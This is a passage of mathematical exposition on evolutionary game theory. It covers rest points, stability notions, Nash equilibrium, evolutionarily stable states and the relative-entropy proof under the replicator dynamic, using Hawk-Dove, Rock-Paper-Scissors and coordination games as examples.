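Two interior rest points require a coincidence in the payoffs. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, write the condition for an interior rest point as $n$ linear equations in the $n$ shares. Of these, $n-1$ set the payoffs of neighbouring strategies in the list equal, and the last makes the shares sum to one. For 1-2-3 coordination they are

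$$x_1 - 2x_2 = 0, \qquad 2x_2 - 3x_3 = 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1.$$

If the determinant of the coefficients is not zero, the system has exactly one solution. Cramer's rule gives it as

$$x_i = \frac{C_i}{C_1 + \dots + C_n},$$

where $C_i$ is the cofactor of the $i$-th entry in the last row, meaning the determinant that remains after deleting that row and column $i$, with the usual alternating sign. Here the cofactors are 6, 3 and 2. They add up to 11, so the rest point is $(6/11, 3/11, 2/11)$.

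The solution of the equations may lie outside the simplex. Chen and colleagues show that a unique interior rest point exists exactly when all the cofactors are non-zero and have the same sign. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the cofactors are 3 and −1, which gives shares of 3/2 and −1/2, so there is no interior rest point.

If the determinant is zero, the equations have either no solution or infinitely many. This happens only for exceptional matrices, because the determinant is a polynomial in the payoffs that is not identically zero. If we drew the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting such a matrix would be zero.

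A rest point with a given support is an interior rest point of the game restricted to those strategies, so the same argument applies to every face. A generic game, meaning one without such coincidences, therefore has at most one rest point for each of the $2^n - 1$ possible supports. It has at least $n$ rest points, because every pure state is one. With ten strategies, a generic game has between 10 and 1,023 rest points.

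The upper bound can't be lowered, because in a coordination game where agents earn $a_i > 0$ for meeting another user of strategy $i$ and nothing otherwise, each support has exactly one rest point, with shares proportional to $1/a_i$. The bound does not hold for non-linear payoffs. The example with rest points at 1/4 and 3/4 has two strategies but four rest points, counting the pure states.

We cannot tell from the number of rest points how the population moves between them. Immanuel Bomze's classification has 49 possible types of behaviour for the replicator dynamic with only three strategies. Chen and colleagues know of no complete classification for more than three.

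### The lists for the three running games

To find all the rest points, we can start with the pure states, then solve for equal payoffs on each edge and finally in the interior.

| Game | Rest point | Payoff to strategies in use | Highest payoff to an absent strategy | Nash? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk-Dove | all Hawk | −1 | 0 (Dove) | no |
| | all Dove | 1 | 2 (Hawk) | no |
| | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | none absent | yes |
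| Rock-Paper-Scissors | all Rock | 1 | 2 + a (Paper) | no |
| | all Scissors | 1 | 2 + a (Rock) | no |
| | all Paper | 1 | 2 + a (Scissors) | no |
| | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 + a/3 | none absent | yes |
| 1-2-3 coordination | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | yes |
| | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 | yes |
| | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 0 | yes |
| | (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 3/4 | 0 | yes |
| | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 6/5 | 0 | yes |
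| | (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) | 6/11 | none absent | yes |

Rock-Paper-Scissors has four rest points instead of seven because on each edge one strategy always earns more than the other, so no edge has a rest point between its corners.

Two games can have the same rest points but very different Nash equilibria. In 1-2-3 coordination, every rest point is a Nash equilibrium because an absent strategy would earn 0, which is less than the strategies in use earn. If we reverse the sign of every payoff, agents lose 1, 2 or 3 when they meet a user of their own strategy. Strategies that earned the same before still earn the same, so the seven rest points do not change. But the strategies in use now earn a negative amount, while an absent strategy would still earn 0. Only $(6/11, 3/11, 2/11)$, which uses all three strategies, is still a Nash equilibrium.

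### A whole edge of rest points

Another of Loginov's examples is not generic:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are $F_1 = 1 + x_3$, $F_2 = 1$ and $F_3 = 0$. Strategy 1 does better than strategy 2 only against users of strategy 3. When no one uses strategy 3, strategies 1 and 2 both earn 1, so every state on the edge between them is a rest point. These states are also Nash equilibria, because strategy 3 would earn 0. The only other rest point is the pure state in which everyone uses strategy 3, which is not a Nash equilibrium because strategy 1 would earn 2 there.

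An edge of rest points may contain no Nash equilibria. In the Hawk-Dove game with two kinds of Dove, every population made up only of Doves is a rest point with a payoff of 1, but a Hawk would earn 2. An edge of rest points can also contain some states that are Nash equilibria and some that are not. If strategy 3 in Loginov's game earned 2 against strategy 1 instead of 0, it would earn $2x_1$ on the edge where it is absent. Only the states on that edge with $x_1 \le 1/2$ would still be Nash equilibria.

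Such ties are rare among payoff matrices in general but common in models where strategies differ only in how they respond to some third strategy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat behave identically when nobody defects. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) finds the rest points of a four-strategy model face by face. When defectors are absent, the payoff gaps between ordinary cooperators, social punishers and social rewarders are constant. Usually at least one gap is nonzero, so no rest point has all three present. If both gaps are zero, every point on the face is a rest point. Any rest points with all four strategies present form a one-parameter family, so the rule of at most one rest point per face does not apply to this model.

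A small change in payoffs can remove a continuum of rest points but still leave the population almost stationary. If strategy 1 in Loginov's game earns 1.01 against itself instead of 1, only the two endpoints of the edge remain rest points. Between them, the share of strategy 1 grows under the replicator dynamic at the rate $\dot x_1 = 0.01\,x_1^2(1-x_1)$, which never exceeds 0.0015 per unit of time.

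## Lyapunov and asymptotic stability, and their link to Nash equilibrium

A population at a rest point stays there unless something disturbs it. In practice, some agents make mistakes, newcomers bring their own habits, and chance shifts the strategy shares a little. The stability of the rest point determines whether the population then stays nearby, returns or moves away. Under imitative dynamics, a disturbance is also the only way for an absent strategy to enter.

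### Three definitions

A neighbourhood of a state $x$ is a set that contains every state within some positive distance of $x$. Sandholm and Weibull give the standard definitions:

- $x$ is Lyapunov stable if every neighbourhood $B$ of $x$, however small, contains a neighbourhood $B_0$ such that all paths that start in $B_0$ stay in $B$ forever.
- $x$ is attracting if it has a neighbourhood from which every path converges to $x$.
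- $x$ is asymptotically stable if it is both Lyapunov stable and attracting.

A state that is not Lyapunov stable is unstable.

These neighbourhoods include boundary states. An attracting corner of the triangle, for example, must attract paths from all nearby states, both in the interior and on the two edges that meet there. No state can attract the whole simplex under an imitative dynamic, because every corner is a rest point. Hofbauer and Sigmund therefore call a rest point globally stable if it is Lyapunov stable and attracts every path that starts with all of its strategies present.

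### Stable without attracting: Rock-Paper-Scissors

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is zero on the boundary and reaches its maximum of 1/27 at the centre. Under the replicator dynamic its growth rate is $F_1 + F_2 + F_3 - 3\bar F$, by the rule for products of powers. Each column of the payoff matrix adds up to $3 + a$, so the three payoffs do too. For the average payoff, write $|x|^2$ for $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. Meetings between users of the same strategy contribute $|x|^2$. Each pair of different strategies contributes $2 + a$ times the product of their shares, because the winner gets $2 + a$ and the loser gets nothing. Since the shares sum to one, $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1 = (1 - |x|^2)/2$, and so

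$$\bar F(x) = |x|^2 + (2+a)\,\frac{1-|x|^2}{2} = 1 + \frac a2\,(1 - |x|^2).$$

Subtracting three times this from $3 + a$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(x_1x_2x_3) = \frac a2\,\big(3|x|^2 - 1\big).$$

The bracket is zero at the centre, where $|x|^2 = 1/3$, and positive at every other state. The sign of $a$ therefore decides the direction:

- If $a > 0$, the product rises along every interior path except the one that rests at the centre. The regions where it exceeds a given level surround the centre and shrink towards it as the level rises, and no path can leave such a region. The product can't stop rising below 1/27 either, because its growth rate stays above some positive number as long as the path keeps away from the centre. So the centre is asymptotically stable and attracts the whole interior.
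- If $a = 0$, the product is constant. A path that starts near the centre stays on a small closed curve around it, so the centre is Lyapunov stable but not attracting.
- If $a < 0$, the product falls towards zero along every other interior path, and the centre is unstable.

At $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ the product is 0.030. It grows at rate 0.07 when $a = 1$ and shrinks at rate 0.035 when $a = -1/2$. The centre is the only Nash equilibrium in all three cases, so being a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine whether a state is stable.

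### Attracting without being stable

Sandholm illustrates a state that is attracting but unstable with a flow that runs clockwise around a circle and stops at a single point. A path that starts just past this point goes almost all the way around the circle before returning to it.

Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, are the source of a similar example for the replicator dynamic:

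| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs are $F_1 = x_2$, $F_2 = 2x_3$ and $F_3 = x_3$. When everyone uses strategy 1, all three strategies earn zero, so this pure state is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, because whenever strategy 3 is in use, strategy 2 earns more than strategy 3, and whenever strategy 2 is in use without strategy 3, strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2.

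The paths have an exact description. Let $r = x_2/x_3$. By the identity for ratios, $r$ grows at rate $F_2 - F_3 = x_3$, while $x_3/x_1$ grows at rate $F_3 - F_1 = (1-r)\,x_3$. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating gives

$$\frac{x_3}{x_1} = C\,r\,e^{-r}, \qquad \frac{x_2}{x_1} = C\,r^2 e^{-r},$$

where $C$ depends on the starting state. The ratio $r$ keeps rising, and it can't level off, because $x_3$ would then approach a positive value and make $r$ grow further. As $r$ goes to infinity, both expressions go to zero, so every interior path ends with everyone using strategy 1.

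The population may first move far from the pure state. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents use strategy 3, one in 100,000 uses strategy 2 and the rest use strategy 1, which makes $C$ about 10.1. Strategy 3 spreads until 57 per cent of agents use it, because it does well against itself. Strategy 2 then exploits strategy 3 and reaches 65 per cent. Strategy 1, which has fallen to 11 per cent, does well against strategy 2 and takes over again. With fewer users of strategy 2 at the start, $C$ is larger and strategy 1 falls further. The population can therefore start as close as we like to the pure state and still move far from it, so the pure state is unstable.

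If strategy 2 is absent, the population never returns to the pure state of strategy 1. On the edge between strategies 1 and 3, $\dot x_3 = x_3^2(1-x_3)$, so strategy 3 takes over the population from any positive initial share. The pure state of strategy 1 therefore does not meet the definition of attracting, even though it attracts every interior path.

### Stable states and limits of interior paths are Nash equilibria

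Hofbauer and Sigmund report that four results linking the replicator dynamic to Nash equilibrium go by the name of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. One is that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. The other three are:

1. A Lyapunov stable state is a Nash equilibrium.
2. If an interior path converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
3. A strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

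Bomze (1986) proved the first result for the replicator dynamic in *Noncooperative Two-Person Games in Biology*. Nachbar (1990) proved the second in *"Evolutionary" Selection Dynamics in Games*. All three results hold for every payoff monotonic dynamic.

The first two have nearly the same proof. Let $x$ be a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium. The strategies in use all earn the same payoff and have growth rates of zero, while some absent strategy $i$ would earn more. By payoff monotonicity, $G_i(x) > 0$. Growth rates are continuous, so $G_i$ exceeds some constant $\delta > 0$ throughout a neighbourhood $U$ of $x$. As long as a path stays in $U$, a positive share of strategy $i$ grows at least as fast as $e^{\delta t}$.

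A Lyapunov stable state must be a rest point, since otherwise the path that starts there would leave. It must also be a Nash equilibrium. If a rest point $x$ is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy $i$ would earn more at $x$ than the strategies in use. By continuity, $x$ has a neighborhood $U$ in which the share of $i$, once positive, grows at a percentage rate above some positive constant. There are states as close to $x$ as we like with a few users of $i$. A path from such a state must leave $U$, because otherwise the share of $i$ would eventually exceed one. Hence $x$ is unstable.

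The limit of a path is also a rest point, because the velocity near any other state would carry the path past it. Suppose an interior path converges to a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium. The path eventually enters $U$ and stays there. Strategy $i$ has a positive share along the path, so this share grows exponentially from then on. But its share at the limit is zero, which is again a contradiction.

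Both arguments require only one absent strategy with a positive growth rate, so they also work for weakly payoff positive dynamics. Friedman proves a related result for several interacting populations, under his condition that fitter strategies increase relative to less fit ones.

The second result requires an interior path because support invariance prevents missing strategies from entering. For any other path, the same proof shows that the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies present at the start. Neither result guarantees that a path converges. For example, in Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a < 0$, the only interior path that converges is the one that stays at the centre.

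### Strict equilibria are asymptotically stable

A Nash equilibrium is strict if it is the only best reply to itself. It must then be a pure state, because each strategy used in a mixed equilibrium is also a best reply. Let everyone use strategy $k$ at a strict equilibrium. The mean growth rate is zero, so $G_k = 0$ there, and all other strategies have negative growth rates because they earn less. By continuity, these rates stay below some $-\delta$ at all states where the share of strategy $k$ exceeds a certain level. From any such state, the other strategies shrink, the share of strategy $k$ rises further, and

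$$1 - x_k(t) \le e^{-\delta t}\,\big(1 - x_k(0)\big).$$

The path therefore stays close and converges exponentially. Weak payoff positivity is also enough for asymptotic stability here. Near the equilibrium, strategy $k$ is the only one that earns more than the average, so it must grow.

All three pure states in 1-2-3 coordination are strict equilibria. At $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ the payoffs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 and the average is 0.69, so strategies 2 and 3 both shrink under the replicator dynamic. A population near the first pure state returns to it, even though everyone would earn three times as much at the third.

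Sandholm extends the result beyond imitation. The proof uses the function $L(x) = F_k(e_k) - x \cdot F(e_k)$, where $e_k$ is the state in which everyone uses strategy $k$. $L(x)$ is how much less the mixture $x$ earns than strategy $k$ when everyone else uses $k$, and it is zero only at $e_k$. Sandholm assumes a stronger form of positive correlation, in which the angle between the direction of motion and the payoff vector, with the mean payoff subtracted from each entry of that vector, is always at least a fixed amount below a right angle. Then $L$ falls whenever a population near $e_k$ moves. This makes $e_k$ Lyapunov stable, and asymptotically stable if there are no other rest points nearby.

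None of the three results holds in reverse. In the game above with only strategies 1 and 3, the state where everyone uses strategy 1 is a Nash equilibrium, since both strategies earn zero there. But it is unstable, and no interior path converges to it, because strategy 3 grows at every interior state. The converse of the third result fails in Hawk-Dove, where the even split is asymptotically stable but not a strict equilibrium, because Hawks and Doves earn the same there.

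### Linearisation and invasion

Near a rest point $x^*$, a smooth dynamic is approximately linear. A small deviation $z$ changes at a rate of about $DV(x^*)\,z$, where $DV$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector field. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the growth rates of deviations in particular directions, and a complex pair describes a spiral whose size changes at the rate given by the real part. Only the eigenvalues for deviations that keep the shares summing to one are relevant. If all of their real parts are negative, the rest point is asymptotically stable, and if any is positive, it is unstable. If the largest real part is zero, the linear approximation doesn't determine whether the rest point is stable.

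At the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the eigenvalues under the replicator dynamic are

$$-\frac a6 \pm i\,\frac{2+a}{2\sqrt3}.$$

This confirms the results for positive and negative $a$. At $a = 0$ the real part is zero, so we need the product calculation to show that the centre is Lyapunov stable.

At a boundary rest point, the eigenvalues separate into two groups. The equation for an unused strategy is $\dot x_i = x_i\,G_i(x)$, and to first order this is $\dot x_i = G_i(x^*)\,x_i$. Small changes in the other shares don't affect it. Each unused strategy therefore contributes its own eigenvalue $G_i(x^*)$, which under the replicator dynamic is

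$$F_i(x^*) - \bar F(x^*).$$

Hofbauer and Sigmund call these eigenvalues transversal because their directions lead out of the face. The remaining eigenvalues describe motion within the face and are the same as in the game without the absent strategies. A rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of its transversal eigenvalues is positive.

A state can therefore be stable within its face but unstable once another strategy enters. The even split in Hawk-Dove has an eigenvalue of $-1/2$, so the population returns to it after a small change in the share of Hawks. A third strategy that earns 0.6 against both Hawks and Doves can invade, because the average payoff at the even split is 0.5 and the new strategy contributes an eigenvalue of 0.1. If it earned 0.4, its eigenvalue would be $-0.1$ and the even split would remain asymptotically stable.

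Conversely, the equilibrium $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$ in 1-2-3 coordination resists invasion by strategy 3 but not a small shift between strategies 1 and 2. Its transversal eigenvalue is $-2/3$, because strategy 3 would earn nothing there while the others earn $2/3$. Its eigenvalue within the edge is $+2/3$. The interior paths that converge to it form a single curve.

A rest point with a zero eigenvalue can be asymptotically stable or unstable. In the game with only strategies 1 and 3, strategy 3 contributes a zero eigenvalue at the state where everyone uses strategy 1, and that state is unstable. If two users of strategy 3 instead each lose 1 when they meet, the eigenvalue is still zero, but $\dot x_3 = -x_3^2(1 - x_3)$ and the state is asymptotically stable.

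Other imitative dynamics change the size of the transversal eigenvalues but not their sign, since a strategy's growth rate at a rest point is positive exactly when it earns more than the strategies in use. For the invader that earns 0.6 at the even split, the eigenvalue is $e - 1 \approx 1.72$ under the imitative logit dynamic with $\eta = 0.1$, compared with 0.1 under the replicator dynamic. Suppose no eigenvalue at a rest point has a zero real part under either the replicator dynamic or another imitative dynamic. Sandholm proves that the eigenvalues then all have negative real parts under one dynamic exactly when they do under the other. For an interior rest point, this is because two strategies' growth rates are equal exactly where their payoffs are equal, so to first order, differences in growth rates must be a positive multiple of differences in payoffs.

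For games with a payoff matrix, transversal eigenvalues also give a second proof that a Nash equilibrium exists. Hofbauer and Sigmund add a little immigration to the replicator dynamic:

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[F_i(x) - \bar F(x) - n\varepsilon] + \varepsilon.$$

This flow points inwards on the boundary, so a version of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees an interior rest point. At this point, the square bracket equals $-\varepsilon/x_i$, which is negative, so no strategy earns more than the average payoff plus $n\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, these rest points have at least one limit point. No strategy earns more than the average payoff there, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

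### How long an unstable state can last

The logarithmic delay before a rare strategy spreads is longer when its eigenvalue is small. If one player in a million uses an invading strategy with an eigenvalue of 0.1 at the even split between Hawks and Doves, the strategy takes about 92 units of time to reach 1 per cent of the population. Hawks and Doves reach an even split much sooner, so the population appears to have settled for most of that time.

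An unstable Nash equilibrium can last far longer. Under the equation $\dot x_3 = x_3^2(1-x_3)$, strategy 3 needs

$$\frac1{s_0} - 2 + \log\frac{1-s_0}{s_0}$$

units of time to grow from $s_0$ to one half. This is about 103 units from 1 per cent and about a million from one in a million. The invader's advantage comes only from meeting other users of the same strategy, so it disappears when they are rare.

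### Asymptotic stability and perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is perfect, in Reinhard Selten's sense, if it survives some pattern of very small probabilities of mistakes. In a two-player game, this means that neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy $x$, pure or mixed, is weakly dominated by $y$ if $y$ earns at least as much against every opposing strategy and more against some. Bomze showed that an asymptotically stable state of the replicator dynamic is perfect. It is also isolated, meaning that no other Nash equilibria are arbitrarily close to it.

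Isolation follows because Nash equilibria are rest points, so a population that starts at another equilibrium near $x$ stays there and does not converge to $x$.

For perfection, suppose that $x$ is asymptotically stable but weakly dominated by $y$. At an interior state $z$, consider

$$R(z) = z_1^{\,y_1 - x_1} \cdots z_n^{\,y_n - x_n}.$$

The growth rate of $R$ under the replicator dynamic is $(y - x)\cdot Az$, the payoff to $y$ minus the payoff to $x$. This difference is never negative, so $R$ never falls along an interior path.

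If $y$ uses a strategy that $x$ does not, $R(z)$ goes to zero as $z$ approaches $x$. But $R$ starts positive and cannot fall, so no interior path could converge to $x$.

If $y$ uses only strategies that $x$ also uses, $R$ is continuous near $x$. Interior paths from nearby states converge to $x$ and $R$ never falls along them, so $R$ is at most $R(x)$ at every interior state near $x$. But $\log R$ rises as we move a small distance from $x$ towards $y$, because its slope at $x$ in that direction is the sum of $(y_i - x_i)^2/x_i$ over the strategies $x$ uses. By continuity, $R$ exceeds $R(x)$ at some interior states close to $x$, which is a contradiction.

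The converse does not hold, because a perfect and isolated equilibrium can be unstable. In the game from Ritzberger and Weibull, the pure state with strategy 1 is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also perfect, because strategy 1 earns 1 against strategy 2 while the other strategies earn 0, so no other strategy or mixture weakly dominates it, but it is unstable. The centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors is also perfect and isolated for every $a$, since every interior equilibrium is perfect, but it is unstable when $a < 0$. Evolutionary stability, in contrast, is sufficient for asymptotic stability under the replicator dynamic.

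### Lyapunov stability and drift

A Lyapunov stable state need not be perfect or isolated. In Loginov's game, where strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn $1 + x_3$, 1 and 0, every state without strategy 3 is Lyapunov stable. This includes the state where everyone uses strategy 2, even though strategy 1 weakly dominates it. If a few users of strategy 3 appear, they soon die out, and the ratio of strategy 1 to strategy 2 barely changes in the meantime. But the old ratio does not return, so the effects of repeated shocks can add up.

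In the variant where strategy 3 earns 2 against strategy 1, states without strategy 3 are Lyapunov stable if fewer than half the agents use strategy 1. Suppose a quarter of the agents initially use strategy 1, and a random 1 per cent of the population occasionally switches to strategy 3, with enough time between shocks for strategy 3 to almost disappear. Each shock leaves strategy 1 with a slightly larger share, which reaches one half after roughly thirty shocks. After that, strategy 3 earns more than the other two and spreads when it next appears. The population moves to $(2/3, 0, 1/3)$, far from where it began, even though every shock was small and the starting state was Lyapunov stable.

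Asymptotic stability is a safer basis than Lyapunov stability alone for predicting where a population will stay. At an asymptotically stable state, the population returns after each small shock if there is enough time before the next. If the eigenvalues all have negative real parts, stability also survives small changes in the payoffs, whereas Lyapunov stability alone may not. For example, the centre in Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 0$ is Lyapunov stable, but it becomes unstable if the payoff for a win is reduced from 2 to 1.99.

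### Which property implies which

The last column gives a state that has the property in the second column but not the one in the first.

| If a state is | then it is | Dynamics | Converse fails at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a Nash equilibrium | a rest point | payoff monotonic | all Dove in Hawk-Dove |
| Lyapunov stable | a Nash equilibrium | weakly payoff positive | (2/3, 1/3, 0) in 1-2-3 coordination |
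| the limit of an interior path | a Nash equilibrium | weakly payoff positive | all 1 in the game with only strategies 1 and 3 |
| a strict Nash equilibrium | asymptotically stable | weakly payoff positive | the even split in Hawk-Dove |
| asymptotically stable | Lyapunov stable | any | the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 0$ |
| asymptotically stable | the limit of an interior path | any | all 1 in the game from Ritzberger and Weibull |
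| asymptotically stable | a perfect and isolated Nash equilibrium | replicator, linear payoffs | the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a < 0$ |

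## Evolutionarily stable states and the relative-entropy proof

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, we could tell whether the centre is stable from the product of the three shares, because it rises, falls or stays constant along every interior path. A similar function exists for any target state, and we can use it to prove that the state is stable whenever the state can resist small invasions. This resistance depends only on payoffs, so we can check it without solving the dynamic.

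### Resisting small invasions

In the original biological picture, every member of a population plays the same mixed strategy $x$, and a few mutants arrive who all play $y$. If the mutants make up a share $\varepsilon$, a random opponent plays the mixture $w = (1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon y$. The strategy $x$ is evolutionarily stable if, against every mutant $y \neq x$, it earns more than the mutant when $\varepsilon$ is small enough:

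$$x\cdot Aw > y\cdot Aw.$$

The difference between the two sides is $(1-\varepsilon)(x-y)\cdot Ax + \varepsilon\,(x-y)\cdot Ay$. For small $\varepsilon$ the first term decides the sign unless it is zero, so the definition amounts to two conditions:

- $x\cdot Ax \ge y\cdot Ax$ for every $y$, which makes $x$ a Nash equilibrium;
- if $y \ne x$ earns as much against $x$ as $x$ does, then $x\cdot Ay > y\cdot Ay$.

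Mutants rarely meet each other, so their payoff in those meetings matters only when mutants and incumbents do equally well against incumbents. Neutral stability is defined the same way, with "at least as much" in place of "more".

Under the replicator dynamic, agents play pure strategies and nobody plays the mixture $x$. The useful form of the definition therefore compares population states. A state $x$ is an evolutionarily stable state (ESS) if it has a neighbourhood in which

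$$x\cdot F(y) > y\cdot F(y) \quad\text{for every state } y \ne x,$$

and a neutrally stable state (NSS) if this holds with $\ge$. Weibull calls the strict version local superiority. It also makes sense when payoffs are not linear.

Hofbauer, Peter Schuster and Sigmund proved in 1979 that the two forms are equivalent for linear payoffs. Suppose $x$ is locally superior. For any mutant $y$, the mixture $w$ is close to $x$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, so $x\cdot Aw > w\cdot Aw$. The right-hand side is a weighted mean of $x\cdot Aw$ and $y\cdot Aw$, so $x\cdot Aw > y\cdot Aw$, which is the invasion condition.

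The converse takes more work, because the invasion condition allows a different threshold for $\varepsilon$ with each mutant, and the thresholds might shrink towards zero. The line from $x$ through a nearby state $y$ leaves the simplex at a state $z$ that lacks some strategy used in $x$. The possible states $z$ form a closed and bounded set on which the threshold is positive and continuous, so it has a positive minimum $b$. Every $y \neq x$ close enough to $x$ mixes $x$ with a share less than $b$ of some such $z$. Hence $x\cdot Ay > z\cdot Ay$, and since $y$ is a weighted average of $x$ and $z$, $x\cdot Ay > y\cdot Ay$. For an NSS the threshold can be discontinuous, but Bomze and Weibull showed that it still cannot shrink to zero.

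The minimum $b$ protects $x$ against only one kind of mutant at a time. Suppose a Hawk-Dove population plays the even mixture, and 2 per cent Hawks and 1 per cent Doves arrive together. Hawks then make up slightly more than half the population, so the Dove mutants earn 0.005 more than the incumbents.

### The condition in the running games

In Hawk-Dove, let $x$ be the even split and $y$ a state with a share $h$ of Hawks. Then $(x-y)\cdot F(y) = 2(h-\tfrac12)^2$, which is positive for every other state, so the even split is an ESS. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the centre earns $1 + a/3$ against every state, and

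$$(x-y)\cdot F(y) = \frac a2\Big(|y|^2 - \frac13\Big).$$

The centre is an ESS if $a > 0$, only an NSS if $a = 0$, and neither if $a < 0$.

The 1-2-3 coordination game has seven Nash equilibria, but only the three pure ones are evolutionarily stable. A result by John Haigh rules out the other four. If $x$ is an ESS, no other Nash equilibrium $y$ can have its support inside the support of $x$. Such a $y$ would be a best reply to $x$, so $x\cdot Ay > y\cdot Ay$, and $y$ would not be a best reply to itself. Each mixed equilibrium of the coordination game has a pure equilibrium inside its support, so it cannot be an ESS. The pure equilibria are ESSs because they are strict, which means they have no alternative best replies and satisfy the second condition automatically. Haigh's result also implies that an interior ESS is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

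### Relative entropy

The stability proof needs a measure of how far the current state $y$ is from the target $x$. The relative entropy is

$$H_x(y) = \sum_{i:\,x_i>0} x_i \log\frac{x_i}{y_i}.$$

The relative entropy is finite only if the support of $y$ contains the support of $x$, since otherwise some $y_i$ in a denominator is zero. All states close enough to $x$ meet this condition, and by support invariance a path that starts in a state meeting it continues to meet it. If a state lacks one of the strategies in $x$, its relative entropy is infinite, which is consistent with the fact that imitators can never get from that state to $x$.

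The relative entropy is zero at $y = x$ and positive everywhere else. To see this, use $\log s \le s - 1$, with equality only at $s = 1$:

$$-H_x(y) = \sum_{i:\,x_i>0} x_i\log\frac{y_i}{x_i} \;\le\; \sum_{i:\,x_i>0}(y_i - x_i) \;\le\; 0.$$

The relative entropy is at least the squared distance $|x-y|^2$, so a state with a small relative entropy must be near the target. It is not itself a distance, because swapping $x$ and $y$ can change its value.

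For the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors, $H_x(y) = -\log 3 - \tfrac13\log(y_1y_2y_3)$. The product in the earlier calculation was this function in another form.

Now let $y$ move under the replicator dynamic while $x$ stays fixed. Only the terms $-x_i\log y_i$ change, and $\log y_i$ changes at the growth rate of strategy $i$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}H_x(y) = -\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\dot y_i}{y_i} = -\sum_i x_i\,[F_i(y) - \bar F(y)] = -\big(x\cdot F(y) - y\cdot F(y)\big).$$

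The last step uses $\sum_i x_i = 1$ and $\bar F(y) = y\cdot F(y)$. So the relative entropy falls at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of $x$ over $y$ against $y$, which is the quantity in the definition of an ESS. The calculation does not require linear payoffs.

In Hawk-Dove, with the even split as the target:

| Share of Hawks | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
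| Relative entropy | infinite | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Rate of change | undefined | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0 |

### From payoffs to stability

**An ESS is asymptotically stable.** An ESS $x$ is superior in some neighbourhood of itself, and for small enough $c$ the region where $H_x(y) < c$ lies inside that neighbourhood. The relative entropy falls at every state in this region except $x$, so no path can leave. The relative entropy cannot level off at a positive value, because its rate of decrease stays above some positive number as long as the path keeps away from $x$. It therefore goes to zero, and the path converges to $x$.

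**An NSS is Lyapunov stable.** Near an NSS the relative entropy never rises, so paths that start close stay close. They need not converge. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with $a = 0$, for example, they follow closed curves.

**With linear payoffs, an interior ESS attracts every interior path.** Every strategy is in use at an interior ESS $x$, so all strategies earn the same payoff there and every state is a best reply to $x$. The second condition for an ESS therefore applies to all $y \ne x$, and the relative entropy falls throughout the interior.

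Taylor and Jonker proved their stability theorem by linearisation, which required a slightly stronger condition than ESS, called regular ESS. At a regular ESS, all unused strategies earn strictly less than those in use, and $z\cdot DF(x)z < 0$ for every small shift $z$ of agents among the strategies in use, where $DF(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the payoffs. Sandholm's *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (2010) gives examples that fail this condition. In one of them, strategy 1 always earns 1 and strategy 2 earns $x_1$, so the state where everyone uses strategy 1 has a zero eigenvalue and linearisation cannot determine whether it is stable. The relative entropy of this state is $-\log x_1$, which falls at rate $(1-x_1)^2$, so the state is asymptotically stable.

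### Contractive games

An interior ESS in a game with linear payoffs is superior to every other state, near or far. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, studied a class of games in which this holds more generally. They called them stable games, and the later name is contractive games. The condition is

$$(y-x)\cdot\big(F(y)-F(x)\big) \le 0 \quad\text{for all states } x \text{ and } y.$$

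When agents in such a game switch strategies, the payoff of the strategy they join improves by no more than the payoff of the one they leave. The game is strictly contractive if the inequality is strict whenever $x \ne y$, and null contractive if it always holds with equality.

Let $x$ be a Nash equilibrium of a contractive game. Then every state $y$ satisfies $(y-x)\cdot F(x) \le 0$ because $x$ is an equilibrium, and $(y-x)\cdot (F(y)-F(x)) \le 0$ because the game is contractive. Adding the two inequalities gives $(y-x)\cdot F(y) \le 0$, so $x$ does at least as well against every state as that state does against itself. The relative entropy therefore never rises along any path. If the game is strictly contractive, it falls at every state other than $x$ where it is finite. The equilibrium is then unique and attracts every path that starts with all the strategies used in $x$ present.

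The two-road game, with payoffs $-1-4x_1^2$ and $-2$, is strictly contractive although its payoffs are not linear, because the left-hand side of the condition equals $-4(y_1-x_1)^2(y_1+x_1)$. Therefore, if some drivers start on each road, traffic approaches the even split.

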